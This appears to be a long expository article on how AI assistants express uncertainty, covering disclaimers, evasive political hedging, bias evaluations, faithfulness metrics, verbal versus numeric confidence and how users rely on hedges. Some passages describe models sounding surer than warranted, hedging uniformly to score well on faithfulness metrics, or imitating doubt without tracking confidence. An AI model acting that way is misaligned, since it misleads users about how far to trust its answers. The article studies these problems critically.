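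Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the question and the risk of misunderstanding. The adaptation would matter more than the disclaimer itself, because a fixed sentence on every answer would restore the warning but wouldn't help patients decide which answers to check.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers became less common. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the decline to particular design changes. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies dropped the disclaimers because people trust and use a product more if it doesn't warn them. If he is right, companies may remove caveats, just as they add them, for reasons that have little to do with the model's confidence.

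### Contested moral and political questions

No future event will show whether social media should be regulated, and an assistant can't put a number on the answer. The tests still apply to the factual parts of the question, such as what a proposed law would require and what studies have found about its effects. An assistant that calls these parts "complex" when it could describe them is hedging evasively.

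A reply to the moral part of a question is more likely to be evasive if it would fit any dispute, as "People have different perspectives" would. An explanation that one side gives priority to free speech and the other to protecting children is specific to the dispute. An assistant can also openly decline to take a side, which is different from pretending to be unsure. OpenAI and Anthropic both state publicly that their assistants should be objective or even-handed about politics, but most users won't have read those policies, so the assistant has to say in its answer that it is declining, for instance "I don't give my own view on this, but these are the main arguments".

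People seldom ask for the verdicts this policy covers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which draws on 250,000 conversations from one week, finds that requests about whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Users more often asked questions such as where a candidate stands on an issue, which an assistant can usually look up.

Developers test for political bias, but an even-handed answer isn't necessarily informative. *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a November 2025 test in which Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two responses by comparing their depth and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%,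 GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic asks for helpful responses to both prompts in a pair, so two equally empty responses shouldn't pass, but whether they do depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 graded some pairs differently. Claude gave failing grades to pairs in which a response said only that the issue is complex and that people disagree, without specific detail. A more lenient grader would count such vague responses as fair.

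The test also scores how far a response acknowledges opposing views, on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic's documentation describes a 5 as a response so dominated by hedging that a clear position is difficult to make out. A developer who tried to maximize this score would therefore be training the model to hedge evasively. The score is also a poor measure of fairness. Grok 4 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often (34% and 31% of responses), but their even-handedness scores differed by 30 points.

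Newer models score higher on even-handedness, the main measure. The System Card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the improvement didn't come from declining more often. Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. None of these figures measures how much the responses conveyed.

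Outside studies have the same gap. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal. GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral texts, but a careful account of both sides and a page of platitudes would both count as neutral.

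An answer that withholds a verdict can still favor one side. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports a study in which 160 US users put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, with the memory feature on and off. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But with memory on, answers leaned about 0.1 standard deviations further towards the user's own party, apparently because of what they emphasized. A filter for explicit opinions would have missed this effect, though it is small and the results are preliminary.

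## Whether hedges track what the model knows

An assistant hedges well if its hedges get stronger as its confidence falls. To check this, a developer has to measure how sure the model is, measure how sure its answer sounds, and compare the two. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, worked out a way to do so. Their goal, faithful uncertainty, is that the expressed confidence of each answer matches the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how consistently the model gives that answer. For an answer with a single claim, the score is

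faithfulness = 1 − |expressed confidence − intrinsic confidence|

If an answer makes several claims, the score averages the gaps between how firmly the answer states each claim and how consistently the model would repeat it. A model loses points for hedging a claim it would repeat every time and for flatly stating one it would often contradict. Whether the claim is true doesn't affect the score.

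### From one answer to a score

The measurement has four steps:

1. The model answers a question once, picking the most probable token each time.
2. It answers the same question 20 more times, with some randomness.
3. A judge model (Gemini Ultra) checks how many of the 20 new answers contradict the first. Intrinsic confidence is the share that don't.
4. The judge also estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, going only by the wording. This is the expressed confidence.

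Suppose an assistant says that a building permit takes six weeks, and 8 of the 20 new answers contradict this. Its intrinsic confidence is 60%. If it states the claim flatly and sounds 100% sure, its faithfulness is 0.6. Adding "I think, but I'm not sure" would raise that to 0.9 if the judge rates that wording as 50% sure.

The judge's ratings of phrases such as "highly likely" generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret them. On 100 examples, the intrinsic confidence it computed correlated at 0.97 with the value computed from the researchers' own labels.

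Because step 3 counts only contradictions, less specific answers get higher intrinsic confidence. For example, "1961" contradicts neither "August 4, 1961" nor "March 1961". "Renovation times depend on many factors" contradicts no estimate, so an assistant that said it firmly would get a perfect score unless the tester excluded it as a non-answer. Faithfulness therefore can't replace a check on how much an answer conveys. Yona, Aharoni and Geva do exclude answers that avoid the question, which made up 1% of answers to plain prompts and 10% when the prompt asked for hedges.

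A simple average over all answers would also favor models that are given easy questions. If a model always sounds certain, its average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence, so it could score 0.95 on easy questions. To prevent this, Yona, Aharoni and Geva sort the answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence and weight each group equally, which gives a model that always sounds certain a score of about 0.5.

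### Results from 2024

The study tested three sizes of Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and works, while Natural Questions contains questions from real users. With plain prompts, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. None of the models hedged, although even the most confident model's intrinsic confidence averaged only about 80% on PopQA.

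Instructing the models to hedge when uncertain helped somewhat. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but only 0.59 on Natural Questions. GPT-4 reached 0.63 on PopQA when the prompt also included examples of well-placed hedges. Telling the models to give less specific answers when unsure made almost no difference (0.51 to 0.54). Yona, Aharoni and Geva also plotted expressed confidence against intrinsic confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, and found only a weak correlation.

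### A uniform hedge would have scored higher

Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. The following arithmetic, which is not from their paper, suggests that this baseline is too low.

Suppose a model's intrinsic confidence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as the equal weighting simulates. If every answer sounds 50% sure, the gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25. The model then scores 0.75, more than any model in the 2024 study, although readers can't tell from its hedges which answers to doubt. In general, a model that always expresses confidence *c* scores 1 − (c² + (1 − c)²)/2.

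| How sure the answers sound | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.50 |
| Always 90% | 0.59 |
| Always 70% | 0.71 |
| Always 50% | 0.75 |
| 0% or 100%, by coin flip | 0.50 |
| A random level between 0% and 100% | 0.67 |

Always sounding 70% sure would have narrowly beaten Gemini Ultra's best result, 0.70. Gemini Ultra did vary its wording, but that score isn't evidence that the variation tracked what it knew.

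The score should therefore always be reported with the correlation between expressed and intrinsic confidence. A uniform hedge never changes, so it can't correlate with intrinsic confidence. Correlation alone isn't enough either. A model could always sound between 90% and 100% sure, with its expressed confidence rising exactly in step with its intrinsic confidence. Its correlation would be perfect, but it would score only 0.55, because it would sound 90% sure of claims it would nearly always contradict. A regular user could still learn to tell from this model's wording how confident it is in each answer, which is impossible with a uniform hedge.

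### Newer models

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised score. The original score works poorly when a model's confidence stays within a narrow range, because some of the ten groups are then empty. The revised score averages only over the range the model uses. This solves the empty-group problem, but it can give a uniform hedge an even higher score. A model whose confidence always lies between 60% and 100% can score 0.90 by always sounding 80% sure, and 0.80 by never hedging.

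Leading models did not score well even with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. The prompt, taken from *MetaFaith* (2025), describes the model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity" and includes an instruction to hedge precisely. *MetaFaith* reports gains of up to 61% from such prompts. Averaged over ten datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. On PopQA, GPT-5 scored 0.50, no better than a model that always sounds certain. Liu and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. Small models that Liu and colleagues trained for the purpose scored 0.82 to 0.84, above both the leading models and the 0.75 of a uniform hedge.

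Low scores may be partly due to models using hedges differently from people. A model might say "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure, which would mislead new users but still inform anyone who knew how it used the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across the sentences where it used that hedge.

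The model's average confidence differed little from one hedge to another. The standard deviation of these averages was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini's mean were 80%, the averages for its hedges would typically lie within six or seven points of that, so "probably" and "possibly" would differ much less than a reader would expect. The same hedge also indicated different levels of confidence on different subjects. Someone who learned from one dataset how GPT-5's hedges corresponded to its confidence would misjudge that confidence by 11 points on average within the same dataset, but by 26 points on another.

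Models were more consistent about whether they hedged than about which hedge they used. Qwen3-32B's wordings ranked in nearly the same order on every dataset (an average rank correlation of 0.88), but the correlation fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge.

### Reasoning models and the problem of measuring confidence

Users may read the tone of a reasoning model's chain of thought as a sign of how sure the model is. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the tone of each step with the model's intrinsic confidence. They measured that confidence in several ways, including regenerating a step ten times from the same starting point and counting how often the new version agreed with the original.

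An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.66 on the revised faithfulness score, and the larger QwQ-32B averaged 0.67. Despite these moderately good scores, the rank correlation between expressed and intrinsic confidence averaged only 0.10 across models and tasks. A model can also score high while hardly hedging. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training, expressed 97% confidence on average in its competition mathematics answers and scored at least 0.90, probably because its intrinsic confidence was almost always high too.

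When Gani and colleagues used the probabilities of the model's tokens instead, the correlation rose to 0.63. They think this measure follows the wording of the text more closely. A hesitant sentence may be harder to predict word by word, in which case some of the correlation comes from the wording itself. The difference is large enough that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured intrinsic confidence.

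### Whether hedges mark the wrong answers

Users mostly want to know whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined the hedges that models use without being asked. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a clear version and an underspecified one that left out who or what it was about. For instance, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

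The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the underspecified questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the clear versions. Only 5.7% of the answers to underspecified questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Hedges therefore carried some information, but with an AUROC of only 0.56, the wording separated wrong answers from right ones little better than chance. A user who double-checked only the hedged answers would check about one answer in six and catch about a quarter of the errors.

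The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to underspecified questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to clear ones. This difference is small enough to be chance, even though missing information should have made the models less certain.

The study has several limits:

- The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, or with reasoning off, and the prompt asked for concise answers. Both may have reduced hedging.
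- The raters sorted wording into "hedged", "qualified" and "assertive". The middle category covers plain statements but also words like "likely", so some of the 75.3% contained a weak hedge.
- The raters at first agreed poorly about the wording and had to score it again.
- They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. With AI help, Sadi and colleagues reviewed these and relabelled 247 responses as abstentions. They published every change.
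- They had planned to ask the questions repeatedly but didn't. The results therefore can't show how many of the unhedged errors were answers that the models would have given every time.

Other recent evidence is mostly as discouraging. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, examined 5,460 free-text answers from four models and found that hedging predicted errors no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50). *What's in a Name?* (2026) asked models about invented drugs. When Gemini 3 treated an invented drug as real, it expressed doubt in at most 1.8% of answers, compared with 5.0% for real drugs. These figures exclude answers in which Gemini 3 rejected the drug, so they don't show how often it detected a problem.

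*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has a more encouraging result. It describes a system in which a model states separately what it knows itself and what a supplied text says. This is how often the model's own claims were right, by wording:

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
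| No such words | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Accuracy clearly fell as the wording became more doubtful, so hedges can be informative. But Qwen used none of these words in 67% of its answers, and a reader who took their absence as a sign of confidence would have been wrong about 40% of the time.

### The case for faithfulness

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that developers should aim for faithful uncertainty as well as for more knowledge. Their argument has roughly five premises:

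1. Models can't fully separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so they can avoid most errors only by withholding many right answers.
2. An error does less harm if the model expresses doubt, because the user can treat the answer as a hypothesis.
3. Expressing doubt helps only if it varies with the model's confidence in each answer.
4. A model can in principle match its wording to its own confidence, because everything this requires is inside the model.
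5. Models already contain confidence signals that developers can use.

The first premise depends on the evidence about discrimination, which is fairly strong for rare facts. For the second, Yona and colleagues imagine a group of answers in which the model has 60% confidence, and suppose that 60% of them are right. A model that must avoid errors has to withhold them all, while one that hedges can give them all. They compare the hedging model to a doctor whose patients trust her because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a guess she still has to test. The example assumes that 60% intrinsic confidence corresponds to 60% accuracy, which a developer would have to check.

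The fourth premise, the most distinctive, is that a model can match its hedges to how consistently it would repeat an answer. This takes no outside information, whereas judging whether an obscure birthday is right takes the correct date, which may not have been in the training data. The premise is clearly true in one sense, because a developer can have the model answer 20 more times, count the contradictions and add a hedge that fits. Each answer then takes about 20 times as much computation. The scores of 0.82 to 0.84 from trained models suggest that a model can largely do the same in a single attempt, at least for short answers.

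Measures of confidence disagree, so wording that fits one may not fit another. Resampling seems the best choice for users because its meaning is the easiest to explain.

To support the fifth premise, Yona and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning models make more factual errors than other models but express their confidence better. But Gani and colleagues found that the tone of the reasoning text became less faithful after reasoning training.

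Yona and colleagues expect faithful uncertainty to matter even more for agents that can use a search engine. Such an agent must decide when to search and how much to trust a result that contradicts what it remembers. If it can't tell when it is unsure, it may look up facts it already knows and skip searches it needs.

### Consistent mistakes

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 further attempts all give an equivalent answer. A perfectly faithful model would state these errors with full confidence. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that error detectors based on consistency do worse than chance on such errors. This almost follows from the definition, because no right answer can be more consistent than one that never changes.

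When a model reasons before answering, agreement between its attempts may be even weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 answers in total. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on.

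Yona and colleagues accept that faithfulness doesn't help with these "honest mistakes". That is reasonable, since faithful hedges would still flag inconsistent errors. But users will probably take "I am confident" to mean "this is true", and that reading will mislead them more when a larger share of the model's errors are consistent.

Even when a model's confidence varies, it may be a poor predictor of errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied models that placed pieces with help from a human partner. The models' uncertainty separated wrong placements from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. If the models had hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median, they would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. Such hedges would accurately reflect the models' uncertainty but would not be very useful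 for identifying errors.

### Copying the style of doubt

A model could also learn when hedging is customary without using any information about its own confidence. Yona and colleagues raise this risk with the example of a model that hedges whenever a question contains a rare name. It could score well, because models are usually less consistent about rare names. But it would hedge needlessly on questions it can reliably answer about an obscure composer, and state errors about famous people without any hedge.

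Training on long reasoning texts can also make a model express less confidence without lowering its intrinsic confidence. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one trained this way. The trained version wrote more self-questioning and corrections, and on graduate-level science questions the expressed confidence of its reasoning was 0.46, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary version. Its intrinsic confidence on those questions was slightly higher by both measures they used.

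Yona and colleagues reply that researchers need tests of whether a hedge depends on the model's internal state. One test is whether a model predicts its own behavior better than a different model can. If both do equally well, the model may be predicting from the question alone. A simpler test is to compare similar questions, such as those about the birthdays of equally obscure people, that the model answers consistently with ones that it doesn't. A model that hedges because the name is rare will hedge equally on both groups.

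### Faithful or true

Users want to know how likely an answer is to be right. They care how consistently the model would repeat it only as a clue to that. Matching stated confidence to accuracy can conflict with matching it to consistency. *MetaFaith* reports that leading methods for the first tended to make models less faithful, meaning worse at the second. Liu and colleagues also see a trade-off and think the right priority depends on the application.

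Yona and colleagues answer that faithfulness is achievable now, whereas nobody knows whether a model can represent the truth about every rare fact. They present faithfulness as an addition to the work on accuracy, which companies have good reason to continue anyway. This addresses the worry that faithfulness would distract from accuracy, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should say when the two conflict.

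Suppose a model gives the same answer in 95% of attempts, but a record of similar questions shows that such answers are right only 60% of the time. A strictly faithful assistant would sound 95% sure. An assistant that said "about 60%" would get a faithfulness score of only 0.65 for this answer, but it would be more useful to almost anyone who had to act on it. Its confidence could still fall whenever the model's answers became less consistent, which is the main benefit of a faithful hedge. Many questions have no such record. For those, the model's consistency may be the best information available, and the assistant can at least avoid sounding surer than that consistency justifies.

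## Confidence in words and confidence in numbers

An assistant that is 70% sure of an answer can say "70%" or "probably". People differ widely in how they interpret words like "probably", so even hedges that closely match the assistant's confidence inform readers only if they understand the words as the assistant meant them.

### How people read probability words

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had about 65% in mind, and the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

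Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of such words. They first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that intelligence evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from five probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
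| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They kept "possible" for events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and didn't want anyone to put words like "serious" or "distinct" before it. Some colleagues liked the scale and others laughed at it, and Kent gave up on making it standard. Organizations that later adopted their own scales chose different numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 60 to 90% for NATO, 66 to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66 to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

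Ordinary readers don't follow any of these scales closely. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies of 145 terms. On average, people took "very likely" to mean 84%, while the IPCC uses it for probabilities of at least 90%. They took "rare" to mean 10%, but European drug leaflets use it for side effects that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000, so someone who reads it as 10% overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

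Individual readings vary widely around these averages. For example, one person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75% (*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*). Several reviews found that each person is fairly consistent, but other studies dispute this. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* puts the usual reading of "likely" at 60 to 80% and adds that context can shift it considerably. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people also tend to read high probabilities as lower than the writer meant and low ones as higher, and some rank the terms in the wrong order.

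"Probably" may be one of the safer words for expressing likelihood. Wark's survey of people in intelligence work, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other such terms.

### Why numbers are easier to check

If an assistant says "probably" a hundred times and is right 55 times, its developer can say the word only meant "more likely than not". If the assistant is right 90 times, the developer can say the word was suitably modest. But if the assistant had said "70%" each time, 55 right answers would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated assistant would get so few right in only about one in a thousand such series.

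Kent met the same problem among his colleagues. Some of them, whom he called "poets", liked to write that a foreign leader "may well" have had something in mind, while admitting that the evidence couldn't support "probably". Kent objected that "may well" suggests odds without stating any, so the writer can make a claim without taking responsibility for it. The poets reasonably replied that many readers take away only a general impression, however carefully the writer chooses the words. Kent agreed that this was true, but he deplored it.

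A claim can be checked if its meaning is fixed in advance, and words can have fixed meanings as well as numbers. If a developer announced that its assistant uses "probably" for 63 to 87%, as on Kent's scale, anyone could compare that range with the assistant's record. An assistant can also be evasive with numbers, for example by attaching 60% to everything. That habit is easy to spot in a record of identical percentages, but it can be hidden if the assistant rotates through "perhaps", "possibly" and "it may be" instead.

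### The case for words

A percentage alone doesn't show why the speaker is unsure. Kent describes a briefing about a newly photographed airfield in another country. The briefing officer is about 90% sure it is military, because every aircraft on it is military and the buildings are consistent with that. He also thinks the country will probably lengthen the runways, but its leaders may not have decided yet. More photographs could settle whether the airfield is military, but they can't show what the leaders will do about the runways if the leaders haven't decided.

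That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to look further, but neither a number nor "probably" conveys it. Explaining it takes another sentence, which can follow "75%" as easily as "probably", so the need to give a reason isn't an argument for leaving out the number.

Numbers can also suggest precision that isn't there. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that many organizations prefer words for this reason. A homeowner who reads "73%" may think the assistant calculated it, when it had only a rough impression. Rounding helps, as does adding a margin like Kent's "give or take". "Probably" avoids the false precision but doesn't show how rough the estimate is.

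The better argument for words is that many people find probabilities hard to use. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, note that even doctors often misinterpret statistical uncertainty. For such readers, a familiar word may be more useful than a number if it conveys the right level of confidence.

### How models do in each format

Researchers first focused on confidence stated as percentages. In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence along with its answers, and in 2023 groups led by Katherine Tian and Miao Xiong simply asked models for it. Some early results showed extreme overconfidence. In 2023 Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju had models rate their confidence in their own explanations, and the ratings averaged 94% regardless of how good the explanations were.

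Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, directly compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed as percentages. To score the words, they had crowdworkers rate how sure 10,000 hedged sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task.

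That accuracy applies to an idealized reader. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings that were far from the typical one for a sentence's intended level of confidence, and kept only about a quarter of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but others probably came from people who read "I believe" differently. Tao and colleagues say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

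They then tested ten models on SimpleQA. With a plain question, the wording of six models separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.51). For five of the models, the table compares a prompt that told them to hedge when unsure with one that asked for a percentage. Higher AUROC and lower ECE are better.

| Model | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, percentages | ECE, hedges | ECE, percentages |
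|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Hedges distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better than percentages did in five of the ten models, and percentages did better in the other five, though GPT-5-mini was practically a tie. Hedges were better calibrated in seven. Part of that calibration advantage may only reflect lower average confidence, because the models got most SimpleQA questions wrong and anything that makes them sound less sure on average brings their confidence closer to their accuracy.

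Three of the models also answered two easier sets of questions. In these six comparisons, hedges always had lower calibration error, and percentages had better AUROC in five. This favors percentages, since recalibration can't improve discrimination.

Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when computing AUROC but excluded it from the ECE. A model that often declines questions it would have got wrong can therefore have a high AUROC even if its hedges aren't informative. This could explain some of Claude Sonnet 4's lead when models express confidence in words.

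Models can learn to hedge without a special prompt. Tao and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B answer 200 SimpleQA questions ten times each, measured how much its answers varied, and trained it on sentences that expressed a matching degree of doubt. On one of the easier sets, the AUROC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the remaining SimpleQA questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 and the ECE stayed above 0.75, so the model still sounded far too sure.

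### Whether a word keeps its meaning

Liu and Cohan found that models barely distinguish between hedges, and that the confidence behind the same hedge varies by subject. Much of that variation follows how difficult the questions are. For each hedge, they compared a model's average intrinsic confidence on a dataset with its accuracy there. The correlation was 0.6 or more for eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5. When such a model says "probably" about an easy subject, it would usually repeat the answer if asked again, but it would do so less often on a hard subject. People also interpret probability words differently depending on context, but a reader can't adjust correctly without knowing which subjects are easy for the model.

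Larger models used each hedge more consistently but didn't distinguish better between hedges. Prompts of the kind *MetaFaith* recommends made the distinctions even weaker. For Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidence fell from 18% of the mean to 11%. Such prompts may therefore raise faithfulness scores by making the model sound less sure overall, without making "probably" and "possibly" mean different things.

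### Translating a probability into a word

Perhaps models hedge badly because they match words to probabilities poorly. To test this without relying on the models' own confidence, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates, such as 8%, 6% and 12% for a flood. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The simulations covered ten levels of likelihood and ten of certainty, in six settings from cancer to restaurant recommendations.

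The score for each task runs from 0 to 1. It falls when a model uses a stronger phrase for a lower value or leaves some of the seven phrases unused. On the likelihood task, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and always chose the same phrase for the same input. Its choices were on average only 8 points from the middle of the ranges that experts assign to the phrases. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78, and most of the smaller models scored much lower.

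No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the prediction, and GPT-5.4 got 0.37. All nine models mostly chose cautious middle phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the exact figures instead of 100 raw estimates didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble with the wording, not the statistics.

The scoring on this second task was harsh, however. Even in the most uncertain simulations, the estimates had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a model may have been right never to use the phrase "completely uncertain". The penalty for unused phrases is also large. Under one version, a model that sorted every case correctly but used only two of the seven phrases would score 0.36. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers by the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

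GPT-5.4 can evidently turn a probability it is given into a suitable word. If models that can do this still hedge poorly about their own answers, the problem is probably getting a usable estimate of their own confidence into the sentence.

### Picking hedges from a lexicon

A developer can supply that estimate from outside. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that rewrites a finished answer so that it sounds as sure as it should. The version that worked best has four steps:

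1. Sample 20 answers to the question, group those with the same meaning, and take the share in the largest group as the confidence.
2. Correct this figure using past questions with known answers.
3. Look up five hedges that sound about that sure in a lexicon.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of those hedges.

For each hedge, three small language models rated how sure various sentences containing it sounded. The lexicon stores both the average rating and how closely the ratings agreed, so the system can distinguish a phrase consistently rated at 60% from one with some ratings of 30% and others of 90%.

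Yeh and colleagues tested the system on answers from five open-weight models to three sets of questions. It cut the calibration error of the wording by 45 to 59%, depending on the question set. A measure of how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right also fell, by 22 to 66%. They call this measure faithfulness, but it compares the wording with the truth rather than with the model's consistency. The rewritten answers also did better than answers from models that were only told to hedge. When the rewriting model was given the corrected confidence but no suggestions from the lexicon, its wording followed the confidence less closely, so the lexicon contributed something.

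No human readers took part in the main test. The three small models that rated the hedges for the lexicon also judged how sure the rewritten answers sounded, which could make the system look better than it is. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' judgments with human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected, but those ratings leave out much of the disagreement among readers. The method also takes a lot of computation because it samples 20 answers.

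### What readers do with expressed doubt

In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant. The difference between the two forms could be chance, but it is plausible that the first-person form works better. "It's not clear" attributes the doubt to the topic, much as "it depends on many factors" does, so a reader may not realize that the AI itself is unsure.

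The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because they couldn't see the AI's answer, they could base their choice only on the wording and their sense of the question.

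Rathi and colleagues also measured how often strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were wrong on exam questions. They multiplied the two rates to estimate how often people would rely on a confident error.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
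| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedges didn't lower the risk to Japanese users because participants were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese. A developer who wanted to use a lexicon of English hedges in Japanese would therefore need to collect new ratings as well as translate it. The risk estimates are rough, since they multiply two rates that come from different kinds of questions, and newer models make fewer errors.

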